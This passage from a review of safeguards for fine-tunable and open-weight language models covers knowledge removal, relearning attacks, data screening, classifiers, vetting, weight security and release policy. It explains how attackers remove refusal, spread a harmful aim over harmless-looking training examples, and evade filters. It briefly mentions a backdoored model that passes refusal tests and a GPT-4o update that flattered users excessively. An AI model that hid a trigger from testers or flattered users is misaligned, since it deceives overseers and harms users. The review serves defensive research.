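The advantage over filtering comes from how the method handles hazardous text that the labels miss. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, even unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one test, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After erasure, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

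For a more realistic test, they removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They also trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science (the strict filter). An attacker needed 92 million biology tokens to undo Selective Gradient Masking, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU. These counts are much higher than Glarou and Jaggi's, but the data, attacks and targets were too different for a direct comparison.

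The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the resulting model did better than the one trained with the strict filter and worse than the one trained with the weak filter, but it retained less knowledge of biology than either. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or help with a task.

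In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-weight model with a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the pretraining data. This was also true for models of up to five billion weights. However, they tested relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge, as they could with a filtered model.

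### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Filtering and reserved weights both require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to move hazardous knowledge out of a model that already has it. They use mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of these. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts and uses eight per token.

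Jin and colleagues add eight experts to every layer, each a copy of an existing expert that hazardous text activates more often than ordinary text does. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, ordinary text updates only the original ones, and the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

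Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, so the rest of the model retained nearly two thirds of the above-chance score. Adding RMU lowered accuracy to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, after removing the life-science portions.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | Hazardous biology after | MMLU after |
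|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 78.8 | 82.0 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| Same, but with the new experts put back during fine-tuning and deleted again afterward | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.7 |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, which describes a developer who finishes all fine-tuning before release. The third row is a better guide to what happens when users fine-tune the public model, because they don't have the deleted experts. In that row, accuracy nearly doubled after training on text that taught the model little or no biology. *Deep Ignorance*'s filtered models showed no such rebound after harmless fine-tuning, so much of the knowledge in Jin and colleagues' model was probably hidden rather than removed. The rebound was smaller for cybersecurity, from 28.2% to 35.9%. These tests used ordinary fine-tuning, and a deliberate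 attempt to restore the knowledge would presumably recover more.

### Hazardous and legitimate knowledge overlap

Removing hazardous capabilities avoids the entanglement between refusal and usefulness, but hazardous knowledge is itself entangled with knowledge that people need for legitimate work. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacturing, which requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. Defending a computer system likewise requires understanding how people attack one.

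Jin and colleagues' method lowered the overall MMLU scores of the three models they tested by about four to six points when the target was biology. Ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions, accounted for more than half of the loss in each model. In Intern-S2, accuracy on those ten subjects was 68.2% after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On the other subjects, the two versions were only a point apart.

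RMU alone spared more of the legitimate biology, but its effect on hazardous knowledge didn't last. After ordinary fine-tuning, that version of Intern-S2 rose from 33.3% to 81.0% on hazardous biology, while the version that had lost more of the neighboring knowledge rose from 29.6% to 64.6%. RMU alone had mostly hidden the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that removing it more deeply also erases more knowledge of nearby subjects.

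More precise filtering can reduce this loss of useful knowledge. Useful documents often contain a few hazardous sentences, and a token-by-token filter can remove those and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford's token filter removed less knowledge of biology than a document filter. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering left the model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop on biology questions.

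Glarou and Jaggi's suppression was also fairly selective. In their largest model, it raised the loss on correct answers by 4.09 for medical questions and 0.59 for biology questions. Filtering alone raised it by 1.27 and 0.44, so adding suppression greatly reduced medical knowledge with little further effect on biology knowledge.

Better filters cannot help when the same fact has both harmful and beneficial uses. In the protein models, leaving out viruses hardly affected predictions about other proteins, so knowledge of viral proteins was easy to separate from the rest. But a vaccine researcher may want the model for its knowledge of viral proteins. The developer can then only decide who gets access to the full version.

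Developers also can't predict well which capabilities filtering will remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* ranks filtering among the most durable defenses available, but adds that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

### Does missing information guarantee slow relearning?

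The case for filtering is based on how long particular attacks took against particular models. As described earlier, Rosati and colleagues proved that the absence of information from a model cannot guarantee slow recovery in general.

Their model that learns a task in a single step has one weight, a. It receives a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs ax. The correct answer is x itself. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The loss and its slope are

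L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

dL/da = a − 1

At a = 0 the slope is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. Before that step it had no information about the answer, but the form of its input already made the task trivial to learn. A pretrained language model may be in a similar position if its general scientific knowledge supplies most of what a hazardous task requires.

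Two models can even contain equally little information about a task and respond to training in opposite ways. Suppose a model with weights a and b outputs abx, and the task is to output x. The output is always 0 if a = 0 and b = 1, and also if both weights are 0. In the first case, one step raises a to 1 and solves the task. In the second, the gradient is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them. A guaranteed minimum number of training steps based only on information would have to be the same for both models, so it couldn't be more than one.

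Rosati and colleagues then tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They used the kind of rescaling described earlier to change how the weights are represented without changing the outputs. They trained each version for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions and set aside 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives medians.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
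|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, new representation | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slower representation | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

With a new representation, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. A different change made the unfiltered model, which had read all the hazardous text, learn more slowly than the released filtered model. Some of the resistance that seems to come from missing knowledge can therefore come from how the weights are arranged, which an attacker can change with little effort.

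In the paper's introduction, Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. That is more than the experiment can support, and they later limit their empirical conclusion to these runs and this training budget.

The experiment used fewer than 300 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original *Deep Ignorance* tests, and trained on quiz questions instead of scientific documents. It also used the full set of WMDP questions, including those that a model can answer by choosing the longest option. Always choosing the longest option would score about the same as the filtered model's 45.3% on held-out questions, so some of the model's improvement may have come from learning how to take the test. After training, the filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on those questions, though the difference could be chance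 in such a small sample. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent and note that other training methods need their own analysis.

The attacker in this experiment had more than 1,000 relevant questions with correct answers. A new representation can help a model learn faster from such material but cannot supply it. The most dependable benefit of filtering is therefore that an attacker must find or create the missing text. Claims about how many training steps an attacker needs are weaker unless testers have also tried the fastest representation they can find.

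### Judging a release by what remains

A developer who assumes that attackers will remove refusal can measure what the model can do without it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. They made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

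OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers. It had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and extra training helped little. Most of its failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which removing refusal does not improve.

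These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison models are now old, but the method would work with any release. It is more useful than measuring a refusal rate, which describes only the published model and not the one an attacker would use.

The study also reports a less encouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. Halving the amount of text on a subject is much weaker than removing it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with filtering out Spanish text, a model quickly gained ability in Spanish when even a small share of the text got through.

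A worst-case test can still underestimate how dangerous a model could become. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might have made the model more dangerous. They also gave weight to how much gpt-oss added to what existing open models could already do, but they warn against relying on that comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add only a little and together bring open models to a dangerous level.

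## What can controls outside the weights do?

OpenAI tested the worst-case behavior of gpt-oss because it couldn't add protections after releasing the weights. A provider that keeps the weights can continue to add protections, many of which a customer's fine-tuning can't change. If fine-tuning removes a model's refusal behavior, a separate filter that reads every request and answer still works as before, because the training didn't change the filter's weights. Entanglement inside the model also matters much less, because the provider can make the filter stricter without changing anything the model needs for useful work.

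Some overlap between legitimate and harmful uses remains, but it is in the requests rather than the weights. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question, and a filter that receives only the question has to treat them alike.

### Screening the customer's data

A provider of hosted fine-tuning can screen every training example with a classifier and reject the harmful ones. This would stop crude attacks, such as the one in 2023 that used ten harmful examples to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. It would also catch harmful examples that a customer included by accident.

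Screening for harmful content can't catch harmless data that weaken refusal. Even a perfect filter would pass the everyday instructions in Alpaca, which weakened refusal in the earlier experiments.

Determined customers can also disguise their data. Davies and colleagues (2025) showed that a harmful aim can be spread over examples that each look harmless, so a filter that checks them one at a time has nothing to reject. Casper and colleagues cite that work when they list reliable detection of disguised training data as an open problem.

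A filter that judges examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the earlier toy model, which refuses while a score stays above 1, starts with a score of 2.0, and the filter rejects any example that would lower the score by more than 0.01. If 1,100 examples each lower it by 0.001, all of them pass, and the score falls to 0.9, so the model stops refusing.

Stricter screening catches more harmful data, but it also flags more harmless data. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless example in 10,000, about 39% of honest datasets with 5,000 examples would contain at least one flagged example. A provider that rejected every dataset with a flagged example would turn those customers away. Removing only the flagged examples would affect honest customers very little, but it would also let through a dataset whose harmful examples were mostly disguised. Hospitals and security firms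 would probably see the most false alarms, because their ordinary records discuss poisons, infections and break-ins.

### Testing the tuned model before serving it

Whatever the training data was, a provider can also send harmful test requests to the tuned model and serve it only if it still refuses them. Gomes lists re-testing after modification among the software safeguards against fine-tuning.

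Large losses of refusal are easy to detect. If a model complies with 45% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses 20 randomly chosen ones is less than one in 100,000. Small losses take more testing. If a model refuses all n test requests, the provider can be 95% confident only that the model's true rate of compliance on similar requests is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes around 300 requests, which still use little compute compared with the training itself.

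The evidence for this control is mostly indirect, from experiments in which researchers measured refusal after fine-tuning. The control should work well for accidental erosion, where nobody has tried to fool the test. But a backdoored model could refuse every test request and still comply when a request contains its trigger. The provider would have to guess the trigger or catch the harmful answers later.

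An honest customer whose model fails the test has to wait for a repair or try again. The repair may be quick, since Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples can restore refusal. The provider could also make failure less likely by running an anchoring defense during training.

### One model under two names

Filters on requests and answers act later still, while people use the model. The AI company Anthropic relies on them heavily. On November 9, 2026, it released a single model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organizations that apply and pass its vetting. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the versions differ only in their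 safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos.

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first such pair, that the two have the same weights, so any difference in what users can do with the public version and the vetted one must come from outside the weights. Most of that difference comes from classifiers, which Anthropic described at the launch in June 2026 as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Another model answers instead. For most applications of Fable 5.2, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

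The shared weights also contain some refusal behavior. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, in the company's tests, the previous version of Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its own predecessor.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Fable compared with Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | In the weights | Same |
| Classifiers and rerouting to another model | Separate AI systems | Stricter for Fable |
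| Vetting of organizations | Application process | Mythos only |
| 30 days of stored data for safety monitoring | Storage outside the model | Same by default |

### How well the filters have held

Before the June launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers set to block requests. The model made no progress, though nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. In another test, Fable complied with none of the single harmful requests about cyberattacks that an outside partner sent, including those that used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a prompt to get past safeguards).

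Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. The company concedes that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

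Within weeks, a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would handle new ones.

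The episode shows both a weakness in the filters and the main advantage of keeping the weights private. Anthropic could withdraw the model, add a classifier and apply it to every user. OpenAI similarly returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million monthly downloads and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

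These results concern filters around a model that customers could not retrain. A provider that also sells fine-tuning faces a harder problem, because customers could try to train the model to answer in a form the filter can't recognize.

#### The cost to honest users

At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Even at a low rate, a filter can flag far more honest users than attackers. If one session in 10,000 involved an attacker, a filter that flagged 5% of sessions would flag 500 of every 10,000 to catch that one. Rerouting makes each false alarm less disruptive because the user gets an answer from another capable model instead of a refusal.

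Biologists were affected most. Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and lacked a precise filter, so it rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry. It loosened these safeguards in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that biology blocks fell by about 85%, with virology and toxicology still barred. Anthropic's own figure covers only harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests related to life sciences research and development still went to an Opus model.

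With Fable 5.1 in September, cybersecurity interventions in Anthropic's coding tool fell by around 60% per session. This was partly because Anthropic changed its policy to let users look for software vulnerabilities, though not build exploits for them. It still kept a wide safety margin, and its *System Card* (2026) for the September models acknowledges that the classifiers would still block some benign or borderline uses.

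Benchmarks give a rough estimate of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. These averages are a poor guide to the loss for someone whose whole job falls in a restricted field.

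### Checking who the user is

A classifier can't always tell good uses from bad ones, however accurate it becomes. Anthropic's example is predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need to do this to design the harmless viruses that carry their treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The request may look the same in both cases, so the provider needs to know who is asking.

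Anthropic runs separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. With Mythos 5.1, a life scientist who passed the vetting got looser biology safeguards, while all other safeguards stayed in place. This is more precise than a single yes-or-no decision about access, and it limits the damage if the vetting fails. Mythos 5.2 costs the same per word as Fable 5.2, so the main burden on vetted users is the time and disclosure that an application requires.

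People who can't get through the vetting process lose more. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations, while the company worked with the US government on wider access. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. They may have overestimated how much it helped, but if they are even roughly right, an unvetted laboratory is at a real disadvantage.

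Identity checks also have to work against people who lie about who they are. According to Anthropic, people who try to copy a model's abilities by distillation often use thousands of fake accounts. One stolen login from a vetted company could be more useful to an attacker than all of those fake accounts.

Monitoring is meant to catch some of what gets past the vetting. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks that are spread over many requests. Data screening faces the same difficulty, and looking at requests together is a sensible response. Businesses with confidential data objected, and the company has developed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks run there, and by default the customer does any human review. This protects privacy better but relies on the customer to investigate its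 own staff.

### Guarding the weights

All of these controls work only if nobody but the provider has the weights. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so someone who stole Fable's would also have Mythos's, without the classifiers or the vetting. Only the trained refusal would remain, and earlier experiments showed how easily someone with the weights can remove it. The model would in effect be open-weight for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published it.

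The stakes rise as models become more capable. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not judge that it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Outsiders can test a filter by sending it prompts, but have no comparable way to test how well a company protects its model weights from theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists model weight security among the measures that block harmful actions when the company uses its models internally, which shows that the company has to consider its own AI agents as well as human intruders. That listing is much weaker evidence that the protection works than a record of attempted break-ins would be.

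Distillation can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights file, so Fable's classifiers screen for it. In September, Anthropic also limited how new customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which blocks a known distillation technique. A small number of honest customers will have to change their software as a result.

Weight security has little effect on ordinary users' daily use, but it keeps them from running the model on their own machines and independent researchers from studying its internals. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers do safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best ones.

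### What remains when the weights are public

A developer can publish filters along with open weights. These filters help honest businesses that want them, but anyone else can switch them off, as Casper and colleagues point out. The remaining controls work mainly before release, or by finding out afterward what people have done with the model.

#### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a few users access first, then more, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Hosted fine-tuning can be one of these stages. Casper and colleagues expect the developer to leave customers' data mostly unrestricted at that stage, to see what people would do with the open model. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. But they could wait if they know the weights will be public in a month.

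Another intermediate stage is split deployment, in which users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its server. The two sides have to exchange data for every word or word piece a language model produces, which slows generation. Attackers can also try to reconstruct the missing layers, which is easy when the hidden part is small. Nobody yet understands well how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold.

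#### Testing before release

Worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss are still rare. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

Besides fine-tuning a model, people can remove some of its weights, merge it with another model or store its weights at lower precision, and each of these can damage safeguards. Researchers have not worked out which combinations of these changes a developer has to test and which are redundant. Even a single fine-tuning attack involves choosing the data, the step size and the length of training, so no developer can test every possibility.

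Developers bear most of the cost of testing, and smaller ones may be unable to afford thorough tests. A rule requiring such tests could favor large companies.

#### Tracing modified versions

By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and many are modified versions of others. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, or test whether two models were trained independently. A developer can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies its model. Watermarks that depend on the text-generation software are easy to disable. Those built into the weights are harder to remove, but it is difficult to make them both durable and unnoticeable.

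These tools can help a hosting site find copies of a model that violates its rules, or help investigators trace a harmful model to its origin. They don't stop anyone from using a private copy, and Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to identify and remove even the public models that break their rules.

#### Duties on people who modify models

A law can place duties on whoever changes a model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 do this for general-purpose models, but only when the modification is significant. Gomes argues that this condition misses the most dangerous changes, because removing safeguards takes little computing power.

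Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. The Commission's indicative threshold for counting a model as general-purpose is 10²³ operations, roughly 40 million times as many. A rule based on computing power that was strict enough to cover such a small job would also cover nearly every harmless fine-tune.

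A duty based on results would fit the problem better. For example, the law could require a company that offers a modified model to the public to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. European product liability law already gives companies some reason to run such tests because, as Gomes notes, those who deploy modified models can be liable for harm. Neither a testing duty nor liability would do much about an anonymous person who has no business to lose.

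#### Cryptographic and hardware locks

A lock would be meant to restore some of the control that a developer gives up by distributing the weights. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret is to multiply every number by 7, so 2 and 3 become 14 and 21. Someone without the secret can add these to get 35, and the holder of the secret can divide by 7 to get the answer, 5. Real schemes are far more complicated and much harder to break.

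Casper and colleagues describe how a developer might publish an encrypted model but remain the only party able to encrypt inputs for it. Users would have to go through the developer for each request, so the developer could screen requests much as it does with a closed model. But existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small by current standards, is at least 80 times larger, so the approach is not practical for today's leading models.

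Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips that check whether they are allowed to run it. Ordinary software already uses similar checks, but using them for AI models would require specialized hardware that many developers and users don't have. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking is useful in niche applications at best. They also point out that a model under either kind of lock is not really open-weight, because people can't run it independently.

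Gomes is more hopeful about controls in chips. He proposes that chips produce cryptographic evidence of the work they are doing, called attestation, and that jobs without it get only limited computing power. This could help control very large training runs, but it would be hard to apply to removing refusal, which takes minutes on hardware that people already own. Gomes acknowledges unresolved problems with older chips, checking at scale and civil liberties, so developers can't use this safeguard yet.

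### Should developers withhold some models?

Because the available protections for open weights are so immature, governments and developers have to decide whether to keep some models closed. Those who favor restriction argue that malicious actors can strip the safeguards from open weights and avoid accountability. Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence supports this concern, although they want to preserve the benefits of openness and don't call for a ban. People share modified open image models so widely that these have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers also can't undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

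The case is stronger because the leading open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind closed ones, according to estimates cited by Casper and colleagues. If that gap holds, within about a year anyone could have access to a model with abilities like those Anthropic now restricts through classifiers and vetting, but without those controls. Anthropic gives a similar reason for fighting distillation, which it fears could lead others to release models with nearly equal abilities and inadequate safeguards.

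Keeping weights private does not prevent harmful fine-tuning, since Qi and colleagues removed refusal from GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from Llama 2. Gomes therefore argues that restricting weights is misdirected. But OpenAI kept the altered GPT-3.5 on its own machines, where it could add filters, close the account or end the service. Meta could do none of this once it had released Llama 2's weights. Gomes's argument supports regulating hosted fine-tuning too, but it does little to justify ignoring open releases.

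Gomes also argues that restriction would hurt countries without local cloud computing for AI. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. For most of the rest, downloading a model is one of the few ways to get AI they can adapt to their own languages and run without sending their data abroad. Cheaper access to closed models would not fully solve this, since users would still depend on a foreign company that could change its terms or withdraw the service. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that users can lose access abruptly.

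Gomes also predicts that restriction would push people toward unmonitored suppliers. Some of the evidence is indirect, because it shows people evading restrictions on things other than open weights. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and 69% of organizations in a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees used prohibited AI tools. DeepSeek R1 is a more relevant example, because a Chinese company released it in January 2025 despite export controls on chips, and no rule in another country could have prevented the release.

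The dispute therefore depends partly on whether someone else would soon release an equally capable model. If so, withholding a model gains time, and the value of that time depends on what defenders can do with it. Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical software in April 2026, about two months before it released Fable to the public. Defenders can find and repair many software flaws in that time. The same delay would probably help much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other physical defenses take longer to prepare.
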